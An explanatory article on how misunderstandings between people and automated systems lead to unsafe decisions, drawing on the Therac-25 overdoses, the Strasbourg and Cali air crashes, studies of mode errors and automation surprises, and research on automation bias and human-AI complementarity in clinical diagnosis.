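# How Misunderstandings Between People and AI Lead to Unsafe Decisions in Healthcare and Aviation

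## How an error passes between a person and an automated system

Clinicians, pilots and air traffic controllers make many decisions with automated systems. Software checks a prescription against the patient's allergies, an autopilot holds the altitude the crew selected, and a scheduling program proposes a landing order for aircraft. A misunderstanding arises when the system's data or settings don't match what the person meant, or when the person is wrong about what the system is doing. Most misunderstandings are quickly corrected, but a few lead to an overdose or a descent the crew did not intend.

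The systems range from those that follow fixed rules to software that learns. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians in the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*, used "AI" only for software that learns patterns from data. They used "automation" for machines that run a fixed procedure, such as automatic chest-compression devices. They acknowledged that the distinction is not sharp, since people have long counted older rule-based medical advice programs as AI. The broader meaning of "AI" suits the history of these errors, because rule-based machines produced the main patterns of failure long before machine learning was used in hospitals or cockpits.

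### Teams and tools

A human-AI team is one or more people and an automated system that share a task and depend on each other's information or actions. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. A doctor and a drug-interaction checker are a team because the doctor relies on the checker's warnings and the checker works only from the medication list that the doctor keeps. A stethoscope does not qualify, since it works without any information from the doctor.

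People usually distinguish a tool, which does what its user makes it do, from a teammate, which adjusts to what the others are doing. Gonzalez and colleagues treat this distinction as a spectrum, with a system moving closer to a teammate as its behaviour becomes more adaptive and it starts more actions without a prompt.

Researchers dispute where on that spectrum a team begins. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers and found five main types of team. In the largest group, 18 experiments, an AI advised one person, who then decided. In other experiments, an AI navigated a simulated reconnaissance flight with a human pilot and photographer, or played a football video game. If a team requires an AI that has its own capabilities and that people regard as a teammate, 25 of the experiments (46%) don't qualify, including all 18 in which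 the AI only advised. Most hospital decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, image readings or advice about a particular patient, wouldn't qualify either. Hughes and Habli also doubt that a finding from one type carries over to another, so results from a laboratory game should be applied to a radiology department with caution.

Some, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, object to the word "teammate". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises his argument that the word blurs responsibility and tempts designers to imitate human company. He would rather have "supertools" that keep the person in control. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes a middle position, proposing that the person treat the system as a handler treats a working dog, as a partner that can behave unpredictably and ranks well below a human colleague. The dispute matters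 for design and blame but much less for tracing errors, because a machine's mistake can become a person's, or the reverse, as long as the two depend on each other.

### The chain from data to action

Information about a patient or aircraft passes through several steps before it leads to an action, and each step uses the output of the one before. A program that receives the wrong weight for a patient can calculate correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose. The examples below are invented.

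| Link | What can fail | On a ward | In a cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the patient or aircraft | The state changes in a way the system does not measure | A patient starts to bleed internally just after the hourly blood-pressure reading | Ice builds up on a part of the wing that has no sensor |
| Data entered or sensed | A wrong value enters the system | A nurse types a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms | An insect nest blocks the probe that measures airspeed |
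| The machine's interpretation | The system draws a wrong conclusion from the data | Software classes a racing pulse as pain when the cause is infection | Collision-warning software treats an aircraft on a parallel course as a converging one |
| Its message or silence | The message misleads, comes late or never comes | A risk score stops one point short of the alarm threshold, and no alert appears | The autopilot compensates for a growing fuel imbalance and displays nothing |
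| The person's reading | The person takes the output to mean something else | A doctor takes the absence of an allergy warning as proof of safety, though the allergy list is blank | A pilot takes a lit "approach" button to mean that the aircraft is already following the landing beam |
| The action | The person does something other than what they intended | A nurse understands the dose warning but adjusts the pump at the next bed | A pilot who wants to slow down turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob |
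| The feedback | The display hides the result of the action | The pump shows the programmed rate while a kinked tube stops the flow | The screen shows the flap setting that the crew selected, while the flaps have jammed |

Several of these failures have names. The case of the pilot with the lit button is close to a mode error, an action that suits the setting the pilot believes is active but is wrong for the actual one. If the aircraft then does something the pilot didn't expect, that is an automation surprise. The doctor who trusts the missing warning shows automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice, or the absence of a warning, against other available evidence. In the opposite case, an alert override, someone dismisses a warning and carries on.

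One fault can lead to opposite mistakes further along. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) show how to trace this at the design stage. They draw the activities of person and machine side by side, mark every point where information crosses, and follow each possible fault back to its causes and forward to its effects. Their worked example is an imaginary airport where an AI recommends a new landing sequence whenever an aircraft asks to land unplanned. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed an opportunity to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

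A program's recommendation may make no sense to an air traffic controller because traffic is near the limit of what the designers planned for, or because a small change in the program's input caused a large change in its output. One controller may learn to ignore the program, even when it is right, while another may follow it without understanding it. An investigator who looked only at the two controllers would find two unrelated human errors, although both began with recommendations that the controllers could not understand.

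The person's reading also has three parts in the standard division that Hou and colleagues use: perceiving the signs, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A paramedic can fail to hear a radio call, hear it but misjudge what it implies, or understand the present situation but fail to foresee that the patient will deteriorate. Failures of comprehension are especially dangerous in a team, because two people can perceive the same signs, understand them differently and not find out until their actions conflict.

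Missing information is harder to check than information a system provides. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes this point about lawyers who draft with AI. A reviewer can look up an invented citation, but a missing legal authority leaves no trace in the document, and only someone who redoes the research will find it. A drug missing from a patient summary and an alert that fails to appear pose the same problem.

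### How people find and repair misunderstandings

Members of human teams often misunderstand each other, and they have habits for correcting these misunderstandings. The habits depend on common ground, the knowledge that team members share and know they share. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process of keeping common ground up to date "grounding". In this process, the people talking try to establish that the listener has understood what the speaker said.

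*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the idea of common ground from conversation to teamwork, and opens with a scene from brain surgery. A senior anaesthetist came back into the operating room, glanced at the monitors and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating too fast. The junior replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", or too slow. While the senior was away, the heart rate had dropped, and the junior's treatment had raised it too far. The reply corrected the senior's understanding of the problem, and the two could start looking for the cause of the original drop.

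A mental model of a machine is a person's working idea of what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Colleagues who have trained together hold compatible models of each other's roles and of their equipment, so they can adjust to one another without speaking. Klein and colleagues note that when everyone knows the procedure, people can infer from a colleague's inaction that the colleague has probably not seen a danger. People make the same inference about software, but it holds only if they know what the software checks for and whether it is running.

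Readback is a more formal repair, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can correct a mishearing. If a controller clears an aircraft to 13,000 feet and the pilot repeats "one five thousand", the controller can catch the error before the aircraft climbs. Nurses do the same with doses ordered by telephone. Readback does much less when the receiver hears correctly but the instruction itself is wrong. If a doctor says fifty but means fifteen, repeating the order helps only if the doctor then notices the mistake.

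Klein and colleagues attribute such habits to a mostly unspoken agreement among people who work together. Each person acknowledges a signal, says what they understood it to mean, and gives notice before dropping out. In their example of giving notice, Alice is leading Bob home from a party while he follows in a second car. If she decides to stop leading, she has to tell him, or he will keep treating every turn she makes as directions.

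Automated systems usually lack most of the means people use to catch each other's misunderstandings. A dosing program can display the "80" a nurse has just typed, but this confirms only the keystrokes, not that the nurse and the program both mean kilograms. A click on "acknowledge" doesn't show that the person understood the message. The program normally has no information about what the nurse believes, so it cannot detect a mistaken belief. It also doesn't reliably warn the nurse when it is wrong itself. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, an AI in unfamiliar conditions may "fail silently with high confidence". They recommend closed-loop procedures, in which the team acknowledges each machine signal, acts on it and verifies the result.

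The person's understanding of the system is also weak. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* points out that teams find it harder to form a shared mental model when they do not understand how one member reasons or how much it knows, and advises trainers to state the AI's role and known limits before an exercise starts. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) stresses that people also need continuing feedback on performance to learn where a system is strong and where it is weak. For example, ward staff who never find out which alerts were true have no basis for correcting their understanding of the system.

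### Counting the errors that get through

How much harm a machine's mistakes can do depends on the machine and on the person checking it:

*unsafe decisions caused by AI error = rate of AI error × share of those errors the person fails to catch*

If an AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and a reviewer misses 20% of its errors, 1 error gets through. If the AI's advice sways the reviewer, perhaps because it arrives before the reviewer has formed a view, and the reviewer now misses 60% of the errors, 3 get through. With a better AI that is wrong in only 2 cases, the swayed reviewer would let 1.2 errors through on average, which is still slightly worse than the poorer AI with an unswayed reviewer. To get back to 1, the AI would have to be wrong in no more than about 1.7 cases per 100.

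The 60% figure is hypothetical but plausible. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw an AI model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

The formula *e* × *m*, where *e* is the AI's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that the person misses, covers only the cases the AI got wrong. It leaves out the human errors that the AI prevents. The total rate of wrong decisions is *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *r*, where *r* is how often the person still decides wrongly when the AI is right. Correct advice lowers *r*, which can prevent more wrong decisions than the AI's errors cause.

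In one of seven clinical datasets that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) collected for *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips, first alone and then with advice from a real AI tool. The tool was wrong in 27% of cases, and in those cases its advice raised the endoscopists' error rate from 48% to 58%. When the tool was right, their error rate fell from 14% to 5.5%. Overall, their error rate fell from 23% to 20%.

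Applied to the same data, the formula gives about 16 uncaught AI errors per 100 cases and does not show the improvement. It also overstates how many errors the AI caused, because in about 11 of those 16 cases the endoscopist was already wrong before seeing any advice. In the other 5, the endoscopist changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The formula also counts trivial and fatal errors equally, whereas Williams follows ordinary risk analysis and considers how severe a failure is, how often it happens and how likely someone is to catch it.

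The endoscopists were more accurate with the tool than they or the tool were alone. That happened in only three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI alone outperformed the clinicians who had its advice. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies with similar results. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

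The risk looks smaller if the person's errors and the AI's are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a laboratory worker who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. Both would miss the same hazard only 6% of the time (20% × 30%). Even if the worker were tired and spotted only half the hazards, both would miss the same one just 15% of the time. By this reasoning, a mediocre AI is well worth having as a second check.

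Multiplying the person's miss rate by the AI's gives the combined miss rate only if the AI is no more likely to miss the hazards that the person misses, and the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour concedes that workers may not always heed the AI and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but expects an advisory system's errors to be largely unrelated to lapses in human attention. Campagner and colleagues list independence among the field's standard assumptions and warn that it may fail in many real deployments.

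The endoscopists' errors were not independent of the tool's. If they had been, doctor and tool would both have been wrong in about 6 cases per 100. They were both wrong in 13 before the doctors saw any advice, presumably because some lesions are hard for everybody, and the advice raised that number to 16. Results differed in other datasets from the same collection. Before seeing advice, radiologists reading knee scans were wrong in 24% of all cases and in 27% of those that a simulated AI got wrong, so their errors were nearly independent of the AI's. The advice raised the second figure to 34%. In a small study of spinal X-rays, seven orthopaedists' error rate fell from 22% to 14% after they saw wrong advice. A reviewer's error rate when working alone is therefore a poor substitute for the share of AI errors that the reviewer will miss. Measuring that share requires testing reviewers on cases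 where the advice is wrong, with the advice on the screen.

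## 1985–1998: Radiotherapy machines and the first computerised cockpits

Investigators first traced these errors in detail in machines that gave no advice. A radiotherapy machine fired the beam its operator had entered, and an autopilot flew the descent the pilot had selected. Both followed fixed rules, and the person had to know what the machine was set to do. In several fatal cases the person was wrong about this, and little on the display showed the mistake.

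### The Therac-25 overdoses

The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, and installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

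The machine had two treatment modes. For shallow tumours it fired a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it made X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable that rotated the right parts into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing would spread or weaken it. The older Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 AECL relied mostly on software.

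On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was entering a prescription at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. She typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

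Her correction had changed only some of the machine's settings. When the cursor first reached the bottom line of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete and began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about 8 seconds. Because of a programming error, it checked for changes only at the start of that period. If an operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom line within those 8 seconds, the new letter appeared on the screen and another part of the program moved the turntable to match, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. Slower editing did not trigger the fault, so the danger increased as operators became faster.

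The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained the code as a "dose input 2" error, and the manuals did not explain it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The radiation was so intense that it had overwhelmed the detectors, so the dose counter showed only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, which suggested that the dose was too low.

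The patient felt something like an electric shock when the beam first fired. He was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P", for "proceed", and the beam hit him again. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. He died five months later. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, in less than a second, to a spot about a centimetre across.

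The operator had learned to press "P" because the machine often stopped for minor reasons. The software classed the fault as a "pause", which an operator could clear with one key up to five times, rather than a "suspend", which required a full reset. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator later testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had also described so many safety mechanisms that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible. Eight months earlier, in Hamilton, Ontario, another operator had restarted a treatment four times because the display kept showing "no dose". An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

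Three weeks after the first accident in Tyler, the same operator made the same slip and corrected it just as quickly. This time the intercom worked, and she heard the patient moan. He died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with her until they could reproduce the message. He had to practise before he could type fast enough. AECL's engineers had spent a day testing the machine after the first accident without finding the fault. This time, they could not reproduce the message until Hager told them how quickly to edit.

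AECL shared the operator's belief that the machine could not overdose anyone. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn in January 1986, AECL replied that no malfunction could have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although the Hamilton accident had happened six months earlier. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose partly because AECL had claimed a recent modification made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, but it left out programming errors.

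AECL first responded by sending hospitals a letter asking them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. In January 1987 a different software error caused an overdose to another patient in Yakima, and the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment. The final changes included a circuit that cut off the beam after one abnormal pulse, regardless of the software, and a separate sensor for the turntable. AECL also agreed to replace the numbered codes with meaningful messages and to make dose faults suspend treatment.

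How much of this was a failure of communication between machine and operator is open to argument. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue", with good reason, since the Therac-20 contained the same programming error but had separate circuits that kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses. The lack of those circuits in the Therac-25 therefore explains the first overdose in Tyler better than the screen does, but it doesn't explain why the operator fired the beam again. A misleading dose reading and an uninformative error code turned one overdose into two in Tyler, and perhaps into five in Hamilton. Leveson and Turner also point out that AECL had added the quick return-key entry because operators complained that typing the prescription took too long. This made the machine easier to use but removed a chance to notice a mistake.

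### Strasbourg and Cali

A programming error in the Therac-25 caused the screen to display something different from what the machine did, whereas the equipment in the cockpit accidents of the 1990s probably worked as its designers intended.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned to approach from the other direction, but changed their plan with little time left after the controller warned them of a delay. The captain noted that the new approach required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

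The pilots could set the A320 autopilot's descent as an angle or as a vertical speed. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and pressing the knob switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

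The difference follows from simple trigonometry:

*descent rate = ground speed × tangent of the descent angle*

The French commission of investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993) gave the correct descent rate as about 800 feet per minute at normal approach speed. For a 3.3-degree descent, that rate corresponds to a ground speed of about 137 knots. The aircraft was flying at about 170 knots, so it needed to descend at about 990 feet per minute to hold that angle. At the same speed, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute gives an angle of about 11 degrees.

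The aircraft began descending from 5,000 feet and hit a mountainside at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later. A 3.3-degree descent would have lost about 750 feet in that time and kept the aircraft some 1,500 feet above the summit. Eighty-seven of the 96 people on board died.

No recording showed which buttons the crew had pressed, so the commission drew up a tree diagram of every way such a descent could begin and ruled out those that the evidence contradicted. It considered a misunderstanding about the vertical mode, or an error in setting the value, "quite probable". It considered a fault in the control panel "very improbable" but could not exclude it.

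The crew could have noticed the mistake, because a label near the number and each pilot's main display both showed the active mode. But the aircraft was left of its approach path, and both pilots were concentrating on getting it back. They had never flown together, they spoke little, and they left out several required calls. The captain had 162 hours on the A320. About half a minute into the descent he said they needed to watch it, but by then they were only 1,000 feet above the ground.

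He had some reason to be wary, because seven weeks earlier another A320 he was flying had unexpectedly increased its descent rate to 5,000 feet per minute, and he had overridden the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer never found out why it happened. He had discussed the incident with a colleague on the flight just before the fatal one. On the night of the accident he could not see the ground, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system to alert the crew to the approaching terrain. Air Inter had decided against the system after early versions gave many false alarms in French tests in the 1970s. The airline had begun buying a better version for its A320s but had not yet installed it. After the accident, Airbus changed the panel so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300".

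The Cali accident began when a pilot entered a single letter into a cockpit computer. On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when the controller offered the crew a more direct approach. They accepted, although it left them little time to lose height and prepare. The approach passed over a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter "R". One of the pilots typed "R" into the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. The computer stored Rozo under its full name, and the first beacon it listed for "R" was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away.

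The pilot selected it, and the aircraft began turning towards Bogotá. The crew took about a minute to realise they were going the wrong way. They turned back while still descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. This aircraft did have a ground proximity warning system, and it worked, but according to the FAA the warning came too late because of the shape of the terrain. In its 1996 report, Colombia's civil aviation authority attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who had continued the approach after losing track of where they were. It also listed the different names in the computer and on the charts as a contributing factor.

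The Strasbourg crash probably resulted from a mode error. At Cali, the computer was in the mode the pilots wanted, but they and the database used "R" for different places. The computer gave no error message because Romeo was a valid destination.

### Why crews lose track of the mode

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) explains mode errors with an incident in Degani's own car. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove on at 60, and after about 10 miles he had forgotten that the cruise control was active. He took an exit ramp and lifted his foot off the accelerator to slow down before a bend. When the car's speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an empty intersection.

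Andre and Degani drew a diagram of every state of a car's cruise control and every event that moves it from one state to another. While the driver is pressing the accelerator, the system may be on with or without a stored speed. Without one, the car will keep slowing after the driver releases the accelerator. With one, it will return to the stored speed. The switches look the same in both cases, so even a driver who knows how the system works cannot tell what it will do next without remembering which button they last pressed. An indicator light would remove this ambiguity, whereas better training would not.

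Degani's cruise control resumed by itself when the car reached the stored speed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots for NASA, call this an indirect mode change. The system changes its own mode because of its internal logic, what its sensors detect or how it interprets the pilot's input. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes two common starting points for an automation surprise, which are indirect mode changes and mistaken entries such as mode errors.

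In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots a questionnaire that included the following example. A pilot selects a higher altitude, and the airliner climbs. Just as the autopilot enters "altitude capture", the mode that levels the aircraft off, the controller orders a lower altitude, which the aircraft has already passed. The pilot enters the new altitude, but the autopilot no longer responds to it, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off. The height at which altitude capture begins varies from flight to flight, and the crew cannot set it.

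Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when the system acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilot did not fully understand how it worked in that situation, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. In the altitude example, the autopilot changes mode by itself, the pilot may not know that capture mode blocks a new altitude, and the display may show the change only briefly. A pilot who understood the rule, or had a clear warning that the new altitude would have no effect, could intervene at once.

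Crews generally discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft flew through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, or passed the point where it should have started down, rather than from the displays. This is probably because a mode display shows the name of a mode, and the pilot has to work out the consequences. To catch an unexpected change, a pilot has to look at the label at the right moment, notice that it is different and remember what the new mode does. One pilot complained that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in". An aircraft that fails to level off is much easier to notice, but by then the crew may have little time to recover.

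The Therac-25 operator had to infer what the beam had done from its effect on the patient, much as a crew infers the autopilot's mode from the movement of the aircraft. Leveson and Turner note that patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the problem was. At Strasbourg, darkness and cloud hid the aircraft's movement, and the pilots had only their instruments.

Sarter and Woods asked pilots about their experiences and also tested their understanding in simulators. In one study collected in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip on a training device. The researchers designed the flight around situations that earlier surveys and incident reports had linked to confusion. The tasks tested what the pilots knew about the flight management system, whether they could apply that knowledge during the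 flight, and whether they could keep track of what the system was doing. The pilots could operate the system in routine situations, but unusual and urgent ones exposed gaps in their knowledge.

That result helps explain why accidents remained rare even though misunderstandings were not. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. They could directly observe many problems between crews and automation in realistic simulations. The same problems occurred occasionally on ordinary flights, usually without harm, and in a few cases contributed to a near miss or an accident. An airline would therefore see little of the problem if it looked only at its accident record, and a researcher might overestimate the danger by looking only at simulations.

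### How a small problem goes sour

Experienced people usually prevent a misunderstanding from becoming an accident. Pilots told Woods and Sarter about features they avoided and workarounds they had learned from colleagues. Accidents happened when these defences were weak and several other things went wrong together. Woods and Sarter call these "going sour" accidents. Each begins with an event that seems minor and is recoverable. A series of omissions, wrong assessments and misunderstandings then makes the situation steadily worse while the crew and the automation are both still responding to it.

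Cali fits this description closely. The crew's ordinary decision to accept a shorter approach left them with less time, which made a hurried entry more likely, and the wrong entry gave them a navigation problem to solve while descending near mountains. At several points they could have stopped the descent, climbed and started again. Aviation authorities class such accidents as "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground although its crew has not lost control of it. Woods and Sarter suggest calling some of them "managed flight into terrain", because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

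Badly designed automation makes this kind of deterioration worse because the crew has to pay most attention to it when they are busiest. Woods and Sarter call the general pattern the escalation principle. As a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, people have to monitor more, communicate more and make more decisions. If they also have to reprogram a computer, that adds to their work at the same time. A pilot can easily look through a list of beacons during a quiet cruise, but doing so during a rushed descent takes attention away from the aircraft's position and height.

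Richard Cook, Woods and a colleague had developed the notion of going sour from incidents in operating rooms, and Woods and Sarter later applied it to aviation. They also reported that studies of doctors using computerised equipment in critical care had found the same patterns as their research on pilots. The Therac-25 supports the comparison up to a point. Its operators had a mistaken idea of what the machine could do, and its feedback was poor. But the overdose took less than a second and came from a programming error, so there was no slow decline that a more alert operator could have stopped. The going-sour pattern appears more clearly in the months after the first overdose, when hospitals and the manufacturer repeatedly explained away the evidence.

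Hindsight makes these accidents look easier to prevent than they were. A reviewer who knows that the aircraft was in vertical speed mode can point to the label that showed it and ask why nobody read it, but the crew had no reason to single out that label from everything else in front of them. Woods and Sarter treat the question "how could they have missed it?" as a sign that an accident belongs to this type, because it implies that the information was available but nobody had put it together.

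### Pilot error, too much automation or poor coordination

Manufacturers and human factors researchers, who study how people use equipment, drew different conclusions from the same accidents. Many developers argued that the aircraft were sound. They told Woods and Sarter that the system had "performed as designed" and that the crew had behaved erratically or did not understand modern technology. One writer, La Burthe, blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft". The accident reports partly supported this view. The commission found a technical fault at Strasbourg very unlikely and criticised the crew's teamwork, and the Colombian investigators listed the crew's decisions first among the causes. Analyses of aviation mishaps generally found that human performance had contributed to about 70 to 75% of them. The natural remedies for crew error were stricter procedures,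 more training and, in some proposals, fewer tasks for the pilot.

Others thought that the cockpit had too much automation. La Burthe attributed this position to human factors specialists and rejected it. Woods and Sarter also rejected it, and their paper presents it mostly in the words of an opponent. But the position had a basis in pilots' experience. Training managers complained that the new systems took more time to teach than they had available, and one said that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". A pilot who flies a descent by hand chooses the aircraft's pitch directly and cannot confuse two autopilot modes. However, the Strasbourg aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, a form of automation that the commission concluded would most likely have prevented the accident. Mauro and colleagues add that cockpit automation has greatly reduced problems caused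 by fatigue and made flying more precise, benefits that a general return to manual flying would give up.

Woods and Sarter argued that both explanations wrongly treated the person and the machine as separate components, one of which had failed. In their view, the failure was in the coordination between them. At Strasbourg, the crew chose the correct angle for the approach, 3.3 degrees, and the autopilot flew the descent it was set to fly. For the accident to happen, the wrong descent had to look much like the right one on the panel, and the crew had to be too busy to see the difference. The remedy would then include displays that show what the automation will do next, training on how the modes behave, and procedures that give crews time to check.

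Leveson and Turner had already objected on similar grounds to explaining accidents as "human error". The term can cover nearly every cause, including a designer's decision to leave out a safety circuit. They considered "software error" almost as unhelpful, because it implies that only perfect software could prevent the next accident.

Almost any accident involving a person and a computer can be described afterwards as a breakdown in coordination, so a list of accidents that fit that description is only a weak test of the coordination view. The view also risks excusing real lapses. The Strasbourg crew left out required calls that were meant to catch this sort of mistake, regardless of the panel's design. Woods and Sarter themselves wrote that only future data would show whether going-sour accidents were becoming a larger share of the risk in aviation.

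*Models of Automation surprise* later reported a field study that compared two competing models with pilots' experience. In one, a surprise results from an individual pilot's thinking, judged against a standard of how a pilot ought to think. In the other, called sensemaking, people continually build an explanation of what is happening and revise it when events no longer fit. This model treats thinking as distributed among the people and their equipment. The data fit the sensemaking model well, which favours Woods and Sarter's account of how surprises arise. The study doesn't establish how many accidents come from poor coordination, and an individual lapse can still begin a surprise that the sensemaking model describes well.

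The study by Mauro and colleagues allows a more specific test. If surprises mostly happened to weak or inexperienced pilots, more experienced pilots should understand the automation better. The researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which the automation worked properly but did something unexpected, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. Every pilot explained the take-off event, and half explained each of the others.

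| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline | It approached the beam too sharply or too fast to turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot entered a lower altitude | It had already entered altitude capture mode | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off when the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot does not accept a turn below a certain height | 48% |
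| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so it held its last heading | 29% |
| Missed the required heights during a programmed descent | The computer's calculations, which the pilot cannot see, did not produce a path that met them | 21% |

Pilots did best on the first event, which could happen in much the same way to someone flying by hand. They did worst on the last two, which depend on how the flight management system stores and uses data. Pilots' rank, years of flying, flight hours and experience with automation did not predict how well they did, nor did where they had learned about automation. Captains in the sample had on average more than four times as many flight hours as first officers.

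This supports Woods and Sarter's claim about incomplete mental models and counts against the idea that surprises mainly affect unskilled or inexperienced pilots. However, the test was limited because the pilots explained events on paper, without a cockpit display, and some scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. A pilot who cannot explain why an aircraft is still climbing may also still disconnect the autopilot in time.

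Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can make the automation much simpler, because it must handle a complicated environment. They recommend teaching pilots, for every mode, what the system controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target.

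## 1996–2013: Wrong advice followed and correct alerts ignored

The autopilots and radiotherapy machines of the 1980s carried out commands. By the 1990s, some cockpit computers also diagnosed faults and advised the crew, and hospitals were buying programs that interpreted ECGs and checked prescriptions. People could now follow bad advice or dismiss a good warning. Psychologists first studied misplaced trust in automation among pilots, while most of the early research on ignored warnings came from hospitals. Nearly all of this software followed fixed rules, although the programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms had learned partly from example images.

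### The false engine fire

Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA, and psychologist Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. They divided it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid even though more reliable information contradicts it. Both can happen without a mode error, because a pilot may know exactly how a warning system is set and still be wrong to believe it.

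An earlier simulator study had suggested that software that usually gives good advice could lead crews to make worse decisions when its advice was wrong. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave airline crews conflicting signs of engine trouble during take-off. One engine had set off the fire warning but was recovering, while the other was more badly damaged. An electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition recommended shutting down the recovering engine, and 75% of the crews who used it did so. Among crews with a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

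Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). During one flight, the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could use to confirm a fire.

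On a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. A pilot could still defend the shutdown as a precaution, since an airliner can fly with one engine off and a fire can destroy the plane. Some pilots remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown, so an investigator who relied on their memory would conclude that they had checked.

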